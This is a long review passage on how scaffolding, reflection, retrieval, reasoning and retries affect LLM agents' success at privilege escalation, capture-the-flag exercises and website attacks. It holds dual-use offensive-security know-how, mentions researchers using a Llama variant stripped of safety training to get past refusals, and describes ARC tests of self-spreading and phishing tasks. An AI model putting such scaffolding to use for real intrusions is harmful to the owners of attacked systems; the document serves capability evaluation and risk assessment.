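Happe and colleagues counted successes and also read the logs. Many failures came after the model had found what it needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo displayed a file containing root's password several times, picked out the password, searched for it in the same file, and never tried to log in with it. Models read private login keys and did not use them. They also found database passwords in configuration files but did not test whether root had the same password, a check the researchers say human testers commonly make.

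All the models repeated themselves. They listed the same files, tested the same password again, or ran the same search with different syntax. GPT-4-Turbo also tried to exploit every program it found that runs with root privileges, including standard Linux programs with no known weakness. Experienced testers skip these, but novice testers on the same machines tried them too.

The models also often wrote commands that discarded error messages, which hid the information needed to fix the commands. When an error did appear, they often failed to act on it. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, kept trying to run commands with root privileges, although the error each time was that its account was not allowed to. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded an enumeration script but failed to run it because Python had a slightly different name on that machine. In other runs, a model got the malicious part of a command right but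 an ordinary option wrong, and did not fix it.

The two machines with scheduled tasks were hard for both the models and the human tester. The attacker has to plant a change, wait up to a minute for the scheduler to run it, and then come back to use the result. In one run without hints, GPT-4-Turbo found the right script and altered it by step 21. It tried to use the result over the next four steps, before the scheduler had run. It spent the remaining 35 steps investigating other scheduled tasks and never checked again, although by then it could have gained root access.

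GPT-4-Turbo solved this machine when given the fact list and a hint, but perhaps not deliberately. It altered the script at step 27, then kept searching for other scheduled tasks for 30 steps. At step 58 it ran a routine search for programs that run with root privileges and found the one its change had created. Happe and colleagues could not tell whether the model had remembered its change or found the program by chance. The human tester, by contrast, set up a file that would change once the task had run, and watched it.

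No setup solved the other scheduled task, which requires an extra trick with file names. The tester also failed on it, even with a hint.

These failures do not fit the simple calculation in which an attack fails because one of its steps does. In the run without hints, every step up to the last had worked, and the agent only needed to repeat an action a minute later. Software that tracked unfinished actions, or a command that waited for the scheduler, might have been enough. But a terminal loop does not prevent a model from trying a password shown on the screen, so the model was responsible for that failure.

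### What the task leaves out

The agent starts with a working account and its password and stops once it is root, so this is not an end-to-end attack. Most of the attacks are also short once the agent has found the weakness, and several need only one more command. Happe and Cito (2025) later moved on to company networks in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*

The machines are also simpler than real ones because each is certain to have a weakness, and the testbed leaves out flaws in the kernel and in particular software products. So the study doesn't settle Chauvin's doubt that GPT-4-Turbo could support a competent hacking agent. But at this one stage, a very small addition, one more model call per step, may have helped as much as the researchers' hints.

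Newer models no longer need the fact list. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran several of them ten times on each of the twelve scenarios, in a loop with equivalent actions but no fact list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 became root in all 120 runs within 20 steps. Qwen3 4B, an open model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, succeeded in 40.8% of runs before any special training, more than GPT-4-Turbo managed in 60 steps with raw history.

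The comparison with 2023 is loose, because a step in the newer loop can contain several commands and because by 2026 the testbed had been public long enough for its solutions to have entered training data. Prompting still mattered for the small model, whose success rate fell to 21.7% when Normann and colleagues cut the instructions to a minimum. But Claude's result is so far above anything GPT-4-Turbo achieved, even with hints, that these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. On this task at least, Chauvin was right that better models would make elaborate scaffolding unnecessary.

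## Chain of thought, reflection and retrieval measured separately

The fact list combined memory with reflection, so it is unclear how much each one helped GPT-4-Turbo. Probst and colleagues separated these effects by adding five techniques to the same program, hackingBuddyGPT, each of which could be switched on or off. They tested it on the same twelve machines.

A tester who uses a cloud model has to send a client's files and passwords to another company, so the researchers wanted to know whether small open models could do the job on local hardware with enough scaffolding. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini for comparison. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to write attack commands, so they ran a variant without its safety training.

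### Five techniques and the failures they target

Probst and colleagues chose the techniques by comparing GPT-4-Turbo's logs with those of Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. The small models had six recurring problems. They wrote long, tangled commands that failed, called actions that did not exist, explored at random, repeated themselves, ignored what commands returned, and lacked knowledge of some exploits. Only Llama 3 8B had the first two problems; Llama 3.1 8B did not have them, even without scaffolding.

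Chain of thought targets most of the problems on this list, since a model that writes out its reasoning may notice that it has already run a command. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the usual way to elicit this reasoning, did not help the models in the study. The researchers replaced it with a longer instruction to understand the problem and extract the most important facts before thinking step by step about the next command. GPT-4o mini tended to skip the facts and go straight to its reasoning, which averaged 76 tokens, compared with 328 for Llama 3.1 8B.

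Reflection is meant to keep the model from ignoring output and repeating itself. After each command, an extra call has the model analyze whether the output reveals a way to become root, and this analysis goes into the next prompt. The model had produced this kind of analysis by accident in the fact list, but here it is prompted to do so.

Retrieval is meant to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Another model call turns the latest output into a search query, and the program looks for matching passages in 43 pages of HackTricks and in GTFOBins, a catalogue of 390 ordinary Unix programs that an attacker can misuse. It then passes up to 1,200 tokens of what it finds to the reflection call. An early version put the retrieved text straight into the prompt for the next command, but the prompt then contained so much text that Llama 3.1 8B often overlooked the hint or the important part of the analysis.

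History compression also deals with crowding. The program keeps the list of past commands but deletes every output except the latest. Unlike the fact list, this takes no extra model call. The agent can lose a finding it doesn't use immediately, although in most cases it found the weakness again later.

The last technique, a checklist in the prompt, is meant to reduce random exploration. It has 47 reconnaissance commands in 12 categories, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. It covers where to look but not how to exploit what the model finds.

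With everything switched on, the agent makes three model calls per round instead of one.

### Results with and without hints

Each model had three tries at each machine, with up to 40 rounds per try and a context window of about 8,000 tokens. The hints were the same as in the GPT-4-Turbo study. The table shows the share of the twelve machines that each model solved at least once, so one machine counts for about 8 percentage points.

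| Model | Plain program | Five techniques | Hints | Techniques and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | not run | 67% | not run |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 42% | 25% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 25% | 33% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 17% | 8% | 67% |

Probst and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with the techniques, so their study does not measure what the techniques would add to it. Their claim that small models can match or outperform GPT-4o is based on comparing small models using five techniques with GPT-4o using none.

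GPT-4o mini gives the best indication of what scaffolding does for a model from that family. Without hints, the techniques raised the number of machines it solved from one to five, as many as GPT-4o solved without the techniques, so on this testbed scaffolding helped about as much as switching to the larger model. GPT-4o might gain less, because it already does some of what the techniques force a small model to do. But it might also gain more, since GPT-4-Turbo gained more from the fact list than any weaker model did.

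Without hints, the fact list gained the open models only one machine each. Hints alone also helped the two smallest models little. But the fact list and hints together took Llama 3.1 8B from one machine to eight, whereas for GPT-4-Turbo the gains from the two had overlapped.

The logs suggest that this is because the small models needed help with both the search and the attack. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B located the weakness on seven of the twelve machines but ignored it or failed to exploit it, and improving only their search or only their attack gained them almost nothing. GPT-4-Turbo could usually finish an attack once it looked in the right place, so anything that improved its search was enough.

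Probst and colleagues conclude that small models did badly at first because of inadequate scaffolding rather than a lack of capacity. This holds only for the runs with hints. Without hints, Llama 3.1 8B failed on ten of the twelve machines, even with all five techniques and three tries at each. Qwen3 4B, a newer model half its size, had a higher success rate in single runs of Normann and colleagues' plain loop, with half as many rounds. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 4B's prompt contained general advice on privilege escalation. Even so, for these small models, a newer release seems to have helped more than the five techniques.

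The comparison between the plain program and the full version also doesn't hold the number of model calls equal. Two of the three calls in each round are for the scaffolding, so the plain program could have had three times as many rounds or tries with the same number of calls. Shorter prompts offset part of the extra computation for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, whose prompts mostly stayed below 4,000 tokens instead of reaching 7,000 or 8,000, but prompts grew longer for the two smallest models.

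### Which technique did the work

To separate the techniques' effects, Probst and colleagues used a factorial design, which tests every combination of techniques. Five techniques that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. Retrieved passages go only to the reflection call, so retrieval has no effect when reflection is off. Eight combinations are therefore duplicates, which leaves 24 distinct ones. The researchers ran all 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, always with hints.

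With hints but none of the five techniques, the model solved 17% of the machines. Reflection alone raised this to 50%, as did history compression alone. Chain of thought alone raised it to 42%, and the checklist alone left it at 17%. The best result was 67%, reached both by combining reflection, chain of thought and retrieval and by using all five techniques.

History compression looks as useful as reflection on these scores partly because they count the best of three tries. Out of 36 runs each, the plain program with hints succeeded in 6, chain of thought in 8, history compression in 9 and reflection in 15. Chain of thought and compression let the model succeed occasionally on more machines, whereas reflection let it succeed repeatedly.

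None of the eight combinations without reflection solved more than six machines, while 11 of the 16 with reflection solved seven or eight.

Probst and colleagues describe the benefits of reflection, chain of thought and retrieval as largely additive. This holds for the last few machines. The agent solved six with reflection alone, seven when either chain of thought or retrieval was added, and eight with all three. But the larger gains overlap. From a baseline of two machines, reflection alone added four and chain of thought alone added three, so additive effects would have brought the total to nine. The two together solved seven. When the agent already had either reflection or compression, adding chain of thought increased the total by only 0.4 machines on average. The overlap makes sense if the techniques all address the same problem, that the model does not take in the output of its commands.

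Retrieval helped less than the best score suggests. Across the eight pairs of combinations that differ only in retrieval, it added an average of 0.25 machines. The agent succeeded in 15 of 36 runs with reflection alone, and in the same number with reflection plus retrieval. HackTricks articles had not helped GPT-4-Turbo, but retrieval had seemed more likely to help Llama 3.1 8B because that model clearly lacked some of the knowledge.

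The checklist lowered the score in five of its twelve pairs and raised it in one. This is probably an unfair test, because the checklist is meant to help the agent find a weakness, and the hints in these runs had already pointed to it. The checklist's effect on its own, without hints, is unknown.

In most combinations other than the full set, chain of thought made no difference. An ordinary ablation would have missed this and made chain of thought look as important as reflection, because removing either one from the full set lowered the score from eight machines to five. The factorial design was therefore useful, but some of this pattern is chance. At least three of the eight machines in the best combination depended on a single successful run, so repeating the experiment could easily change the ranking by a machine or two. Only the advantage of reflection is large enough to rely on, and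 only for one small model with hints.

### Finding the weakness

Without hints, no model solved any machine in the category the researchers call information disclosure, where the way in is a stored login key or a password left in a configuration file or the command history. They report that no model, including GPT-4o, searched files for passwords unless a hint suggested it, although human testers do this routinely. But GPT-4o solved one machine with a password in a file in two of its three tries, so it must sometimes have come across a password without searching for it.

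Probst and colleagues divide the problem into finding a suspicious item and recognising that it matters. The checklist helped with the first. In the early version, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B found the weakness in every run on every machine for which the checklist had a relevant command. But GPT-4o, which wrote the checklist, included no commands for finding passwords in users' files, and the models did not search for them on their own.

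The ability to recognize a weakness is harder to add through scaffolding. On one machine, the weakness is that Python runs with root privileges. All the models listed the programs with root privileges, including Python, but then concentrated on standard programs that normally have them. Reflection helps a model reason about an output, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to recognize an unusual item.

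The researchers argue that their hints are realistic because enumeration tools routinely produce similar information. But one such tool had helped GPT-4-Turbo much less than the hints did, and the agent still has to decide which of the many suspicious settings in the tool's report matters.

Hints also caused errors. One is about a periodic backup script, and every model responded by looking for a file named "backup". Another is that some binaries connected with sudo, the Linux command for running programs as root, might be bad. Llama 3.1 8B had already identified the right weakness, but it took the hint as advice not to trust sudo and declined to carry out the attack.

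Retrieved passages often described tools that were not installed on the target, and the models then wrote commands for them. The researchers suggest filtering the passages against a list of the target's installed tools. In some early runs, retrieval supplied the correct command and the model changed it into one that did not work. Small models also tended to issue several commands at once, which mixed their outputs and made the next search query less specific.

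### When the model already reasons

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write long reasoning before they answer. Prompting these models for chain of thought may add nothing. Probst and colleagues suggest that their techniques make small models write out steps that larger models carry out implicitly. If so, built-in reasoning should make chain-of-thought prompts redundant before it does the same to reflection on tool output, because that output does not exist until the command has run.

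Some of these models let the user switch reasoning off, so the first part of this view can be tested. Normann and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning on the twelve privilege-escalation scenarios, using a plain loop and ten runs per scenario. Qwen3 14B gained root access within 20 rounds in 51.7% of runs with reasoning and 27.5% without it. Qwen3 8B did so in 30.8% and 20.0% of runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

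The same researchers also used training to add reasoning to a model. They collected successful attacks by a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and trained three copies of Qwen3 4B on 2,000 of them. One copy was trained without the written reasoning, another with the reasoning shortened to brief notes between commands, and a third with all of it. On newly generated machines, the copies succeeded in 56.4%, 58.2% and 73.2% of runs respectively, with 500 runs each. Compared with no reasoning, the brief notes added only about 2 points, while the full reasoning added about 17. Normann and colleagues think the small model learned from the way the larger one explored and recovered from dead ends. If so, the training passed on some reflection as well as chain of thought.

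On capture-the-flag exercises, the effect of built-in reasoning is much less clear. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with and without reasoning, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, reasoning changed none of the scores. On AutoPenBench, which has 33 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18.2% to 27.3% with reasoning (three more tasks), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15.2% to 9.1% (two fewer) and Qwen3-32B from 12.1% to 9.1% (one fewer). Differences this small are weak evidence in either direction.

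Larger and newer models show hardly any difference between having reasoning on and off. In *CT0* (2026), two of them were tested on 171 subtasks from 40 challenges. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 subtasks with reasoning at maximum effort and 93 with it off, and alias3-max solved 97 with it on and 96 with it off. Alias3-max completed 17 whole challenges with reasoning on and 13 with it off, but it had only one attempt at each subtask.

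*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning helps on such exercises. Qwen-2.5-32b-instruct had a success rate of 2.5%, while QwQ, built from the same underlying model with additional training in reasoning, reached 10.0%. That training may have changed more than the reasoning, so this comparison is less controlled than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

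Models therefore no longer seem to need a special prompt to produce a chain of thought. How much it helps depends on the task and the model. It made a large difference to a 14-billion-parameter model searching an unfamiliar machine, but almost none to large models on short subtasks. The large models may be able to choose good commands without it, or their failures may have causes that more reasoning before the command can't fix.

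Kong and colleagues favour the second explanation. They attribute the failures in their tests to poor recovery from errors, trouble with complex plans and misread feedback. Reflection is supposed to address two of these problems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports little self-correction. Agents could submit three flags per challenge, but 83 of the 90 successful solutions were right the first time. But this count covers only submitted flags, and an agent may have corrected many commands before submitting one.

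In their survey, He and colleagues argue that an agent that retries without diagnosing its failure tends to repeat the mistake. They cite VulnBot, an agent that classifies each failure as a problem with the tool or with the strategy, then chooses a remedy for that type of problem.

*APT-Agent* (2026) measures how much error correction and memory contribute to whole attacks. The full agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs. Without the component that corrects failed actions, it succeeded in 50, without its memory component in 46, and without either in 38. Many of the errors were basic. Of the 53 times the agent used Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits, it named a module that did not exist 16 times, and the correction component fixed 10 of those. An ordinary program could catch many such mistakes by checking the name against a list, so not all of the gain from correction requires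 a model to reflect.

The privilege escalation results point the other way. A reasoning model in a plain loop reads the latest output before it thinks, so it can reflect at every step without a separate call. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved its perfect score in Normann and colleagues' test this way, and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed in only one of 120 runs. A separate reflection call could have added no successes for Opus and at most one for V4 Flash. But reasoning did not guarantee efficiency. DeepSeek V3.2, also with its reasoning set to high, succeeded in only 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds, although it reached 92.5% by round 60. Better reflection might have saved some of those extra rounds, but nobody tested it there.

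On harder tasks, other kinds of scaffolding still help a model that reasons. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode and added components one at a time. Purpose-built tools raised its score on the XBOW web challenges from 54% to 68%, and a planner raised it to 77%. On the GOAD network, the tools made no difference, and the planner increased the number of compromised machines from two to three.

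## Capture-the-flag benchmarks and better elicitation

A developer who builds a hacking agent only needs to report the best score it achieved. Someone testing whether a model is dangerous must also consider that a low score may only mean the test used a poor agent. Several research groups have therefore measured how much the same model's scores rise with better testing, mostly through simple changes such as allowing more attempts or giving clearer instructions.

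### GPT-4 with copies of itself

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the released one. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks relevant to whether a program could survive and spread without human help. Three agents ran on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login by phishing, with the student's consent. Few of the tasks involve breaking into a computer, but the harder ones test whether an agent can keep working toward a goal over many steps.

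The simplest agent ran terminal commands in a loop and used chain of thought. It saved long outputs to a file and dropped its earliest actions when the context window filled up. A second agent had all of this and could also pass a subtask to a copy of GPT-4 with an empty context window, or to a copy that browsed the web.

All four agents completed only the easiest tasks, so delegation was not enough for GPT-4 to complete the harder ones. Each agent tried each task only once, and the resulting 48 runs are too few to detect a small benefit.

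The phishing run shows how delegation can fail. The delegating agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. When it asked a copy to research the student, it left out the student's university, and the copy researched someone else with the same name. The scaffolding caused this error, since a single agent handling the whole task would have had the university's name. The agent later tried to imitate the university's login page from a written summary, but the result was unconvincing. Finally, it got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's sign-up page.

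Changing the model made a clearer difference. With the same delegating scaffolding, the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than the pre-release version.

Kinniment and colleagues did not treat their results as an upper limit. In their experience, scaffolding and prompting mattered a great deal, and little research had gone into either. Most of their improvements were bug fixes and general advice. For example, GPT-4 tried to use a file-summarising command on a web address, so they added a sentence to the instructions saying that it could not use the command that way.

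### Four scores on one set of exercises

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level exercises from picoCTF. The published scores rose quickly. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 exercises in the original study, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and EnIGMA, the agent with purpose-built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. The agent that Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues built at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

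These four scores do not form a trend, because the model, the exercises and the number of attempts all changed between them. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its score on the other 85 was 85% rather than 72%. Palisade's agent also had five attempts at each exercise. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts. So the claim that a plain agent beat an elaborate one by 23 points is too strong.

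The Palisade study is more useful for its internal comparisons. Its baseline was the original loop from *InterCode*. The model received the exercise and its last five commands, with each command's output cut to 500 characters, and replied with the next command. It could run up to ten commands per attempt.

The researchers then improved the agent over several weeks. They showed the model its full history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output, and installed the security tools it had been trying to use. They turned on an OpenAI feature that makes replies follow a set format. They also added ReAct, a limit of 30 turns and a planning step. They did not allow text editors or other interactive programs, which they thought would make the agent less reliable.

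| Model and agent | Attempts per exercise | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original loop | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4, original loop | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, original loop | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original loop | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview, original loop | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, full agent, GPT-4o plans | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, full agent, o1-preview plans | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full agent, o1-preview plans | 5 | 71 |

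With GPT-4o as the only model, the new design raised the score from 43 exercises to 79, despite having half as many attempts. Having o1-preview, an early reasoning model, write the plan added only two more. Nearly all of the improvement over the original loop therefore came from the agent's design.

In the original loop, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, both with one attempt and with ten. A tester who used only that loop would have concluded that GPT-4o was the weaker hacker. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini solved more exercises in the full agent than either model did in the loop, although o1-preview wrote its plans.

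More computation explains some of the gain, but probably not most of it. Five attempts of 30 turns allow up to 150 commands per exercise, compared with 100 in the baseline. With a limit of ten turns per attempt, or 50 commands in total, the agent still solved 77 exercises. If each thought and each command took a separate model call, the agent made at most about 100 calls per exercise, the same as the baseline. Its prompts were longer, though, so it may still have used more tokens.

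### Which changes mattered

Turtayev and colleagues also ran an ablation, changing one part of the full agent at a time. The agent solved eight fewer exercises when they went back to the original way of reading commands from the model's reply, without the set format. It solved two to four fewer with each of the other changes: fewer turns, no plan, no extra tools, a plan from GPT-4o, or a time limit of ten seconds per command instead of five minutes. With differences this small, some of the ranking is probably due to chance.

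The largest measured effect of scaffolding therefore came from the connection between the model and the terminal. Chauvin had found that the same kind of problem was his most common cause of failure. The set format prevents the program from misreading a good command, but it does not help a model reason about an attack.

The researchers never tested the agent without its written reasoning, which they consider their most important improvement, or without the longer history. The full agent solved 38 more exercises than GPT-4o did in the original loop with ten attempts. The losses from removing the set format, the plan, the extra tools, the longer time limit and the additional turns add up to 21. The written reasoning and longer history may account for the other 17, but losses from separate ablations need not add up to the whole gain. The ten-turn test may also have removed the plan, which the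 agent normally made just before turn 12, unless the researchers moved that step earlier.

The researchers tried Tree of Thoughts on the exercises still unsolved. In this method, the model proposes five possible commands, the program runs each from the same starting state, and an evaluator keeps the two most promising results. It did no better than the simpler agent, and running ReAct several times worked better. The agent often solved an exercise in one or two turns, so there were few steps for a search or a plan to organise. The results from GOAD suggest that a planner that solves three more exercises here could help much more on a long attack.

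Because the picoCTF exercises are public, the researchers also checked for contamination. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. In one ordinary run, the agent also used a web address from a different exercise. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the set. Their check would not detect memorised solutions. But GPT-4o solved only 43 exercises in the original loop, so contamination probably doesn't explain most of the gain from the new design.

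This study used the same version of GPT-4 as Chauvin, gpt-4-0613. With almost no scaffolding and no written reasoning, it solved 62% of these exercises within ten attempts. The small improvements that took GPT-4o to 93% were much simpler than the heavy cognitive scaffolding Chauvin had in mind. For short exercises, a GPT-4-class model needed little more than a well-built loop and several tries.

### Harder exercises and different interfaces

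*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) drew its exercises from four professional-level competitions. It measured difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve each exercise, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Its standard agent added to a plain loop by having the model reflect on the last result, update the status of its plan and write out its reasoning before each command. The agent kept the model's last three responses and their outputs in memory.

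None of the eight models in the study, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team in a competition more than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the other exercises succeeded. An ordinary professional might take considerably longer than the fastest team. Still, even with written reasoning and reflection, GPT-4o solved only fairly short problems, and most of the exercises it failed were single puzzles rather than whole intrusions.

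Zhang and colleagues then varied the scaffolding for the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version asked only for commands. A second gave the model a pseudoterminal, a terminal session that stays open and keeps its state between inputs, and a third added web search. Claude did better with the pseudoterminal and with web search than it had with the standard agent, while GPT-4o did worse in both cases.

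The pseudoterminal result is surprising because the lack of a persistent terminal had held back GPT-4o on the Bandit exercises. One possible explanation is that such a terminal gives the model more to keep track of, such as which program is waiting for input. But both models failed on most of Cybench, so these differences probably come from a small number of exercises. Testers still have reason to try more than one kind of scaffolding on each model.

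Cybench also has a guided mode, in which the model answers a series of questions on the way to the flag, such as which file contains the account credentials. These questions work as hints, but they can also show where a model fails. On one exercise, GPT-4o found the flag and answered three of the four earlier questions correctly, but misidentified the file with the main flaw.

The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) found that performance varied greatly with even slight changes to the prompt or the environment. The benchmark has 15 original exercises covering every category in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Its developers tested 14 models in 80 configurations, which differed in details such as how the model had to mark its commands. In one format, the program treats anything inside a code block as a command and everything else as reasoning.

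The developers responded by scoring each model on each exercise with whichever configuration worked best. This suits their purpose, since an attacker would also look for a prompt that works, but it inflates the scores somewhat. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving an exercise in each of five configurations, and each is run ten times. The best of the five would succeed in 68% of its runs on average, just by luck. Scoring the winning configuration on fresh runs would remove this bias.

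Elicitation can also fail when a model refuses the task. OpenAI's two o1 models scored poorly on 3CB because of strict safety filters, so their scores don't measure how well they can hack.

### What $36 of computing adds

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with little computing and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from 2024, in an existing CTF agent, and set a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or less than $36. They tested on 36 InterCode-CTF exercises and kept 54 others for developing the agent. The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

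They measured success over repeated attempts with pass@*k*, calculated from 12 runs of each exercise. If *c* of the 12 runs succeed, the chance that a random group of *k* runs includes at least one success is 1 − C(12 − *c*, *k*)/C(12, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An exercise that the agent solves in 3 of 12 runs scores 25% at one attempt and 84% at five.

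The budget could pay for five kinds of improvement:

- **More attempts.** Eight hours paid for up to 33 attempts at each exercise with 20 rounds each, or 5 attempts with 50 rounds.
- **Longer attempts.** Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 40 helped, but going beyond 40 did not. The agent often repeated the same command, and its context window filled up.
- **Rewriting the prompt after a failure.** The model read the record of its failed attempt and wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The program added this advice to the next attempt. The budget allowed 15 rounds of this.
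- **Training on its own successes.** The researchers trained the model on 33 of its successful runs from the development exercises. This improved its scores on the test exercises, but training for twice as long made its attempts less varied, so additional attempts gained less.
- **Redesigning the scaffolding.** The model proposed new versions of the agent's workflow and kept those that scored well on the development exercises. Its best versions beat the original, although the scores varied a lot along the way.

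The best of these methods raised performance from 58% to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Part of that increase comes from a change in scoring, because the baseline agent got one attempt, while the improved agent gets credit if any of its attempts succeeds. Counting any success is a fair measure of the danger if an attacker can keep trying, but it overstates how much the agent improved.

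Wei and colleagues compared rewritten prompts with plain repetition and counted the best of several attempts for both, which avoids this problem. Rewriting did better but required one extra model call per attempt. This is direct evidence on whether a second attempt has to fail in the same way as the first. Retrying helped more when the model first had to generate an explanation of what had gone wrong. Rewriting the prompt this way is a form of reflection, applied between attempts instead of between commands.

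These gains depend on being able to retry. An attacker can make unlimited attempts at a program copied to their own machine, but a live system may lock an account after several failed logins or record the attack. Wei and colleagues call such systems stateful and allow only one attempt at them. An attacker can still use longer runs, training and redesigned scaffolding, but these produced smaller gains under the same budget. InterCode-CTF scores from many attempts may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model could attack a network with active defenders.

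### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 36 exercises on InterCode-CTF is hard to compare with a gain of four machines in Happe and colleagues' testbed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* and given an enhancement such as scaffolding performs as well as a model trained with compute *C′* without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

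One of their examples uses Google's PaLM models. On two sets of maths word problems, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. Chain of thought was therefore worth at least a ninefold increase in training compute on these problems, though each answer took up to ten times as much compute to produce. Davidson and colleagues warn that the ninefold figure is probably too high, because the larger PaLM was trained on too little text for its size. Newer models gave smaller estimates.

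They estimate that most of the enhancements they reviewed improve performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Their best example of an agent searches through possible solutions to coding problems, and it let GPT-3.5 outperform an ordinarily prompted GPT-4. They put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain is more than 10, though the agent used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

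This comparison has a meaningful baseline for writing a short program, which a plain model can do in one reply, but usually not for hacking. Without scaffolding, a model can't run a command or see its output, so it would fail at most intrusions however much compute went into its training, and *C′* would be undefined. Davidson and colleagues exclude many agents for this reason and suggest comparing two kinds of scaffolding instead.

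The Palisade results show that this is difficult too. Expressing the new design as a compute-equivalent gain would require a model that solves 79 exercises in the original loop, and none of those in the table came close. Extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones would not work either, because GPT-4o scored below GPT-4 in that loop, so the trend is downward. Researchers outside OpenAI also have only estimates of GPT-4's training compute. A usable figure would require testing a family of models of different sizes in both agents, on exercises hard enough that no model solves nearly all of them.

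### The benchmarks in 2026

Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated in December 2024, meaning it no longer distinguished between leading models. Researchers still use it to test weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for instance, uses it to test small models that run on local hardware.

On Cybench, the budget still affects the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed runs and counted a run as a failure if it had spent more than $0.80 before succeeding. Several models lost successes under this limit, some many more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost almost none, but its original budget had been low, so the limit had few successes to remove.

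Scaffolding still seems to matter. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviewed results from Cybench, InterCode and NYU CTF, a set of university-level exercises. It found that agent scaffolding raised scores substantially in every category, most in web exercises and least in cryptography that requires new mathematics. The review combines studies that used different models, so it can't show how much of this benefit remains for the newest ones.

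As agents solve more exercises, researchers have also begun to question what a solved exercise means. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) argues that scoring runs only as solved or unsolved hides differences in ability, and gives partial credit instead. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a program that checks only the flag will count a run as a success even if the agent remembered a public solution, found a write-up or guessed. The paper presents a tool that reconstructs each run and checks whether the agent carried out the attack. This tool would be particularly useful for comparing scaffolding with and without web search.

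## GPT-4 agents against websites and real vulnerabilities, alone and in teams

Capture-the-flag exercises are designed to have a solution, and players know that one exists. In 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three studies that tested GPT-4 on more realistic targets. In the first, GPT-4 attacked websites that the researchers had built. In the second, it tried to exploit publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, and in the third, it tried to exploit the same kind of vulnerabilities without being given a description of them. The first two studies used a single agent with very little scaffolding, and the third used a team of agents.

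### Fifteen weak websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built 15 websites in an isolated environment, each with a different weakness. Several were open to SQL injection, in which a site passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. Others allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The agent had a goal for each site, such as stealing private user information. The researchers prompted it to hack the site but did not name the weakness.

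GPT-4 had a terminal, a Python interpreter and a browser that it controlled through software, without images. It could consult six public documents, one on web hacking in general and five on three types of attack. Its detailed prompt included instructions to be creative, to follow promising strategies to the end and to try new ones after a failure. Fang and colleagues say such an agent takes as few as 85 lines of code, because standard software handles the rest.

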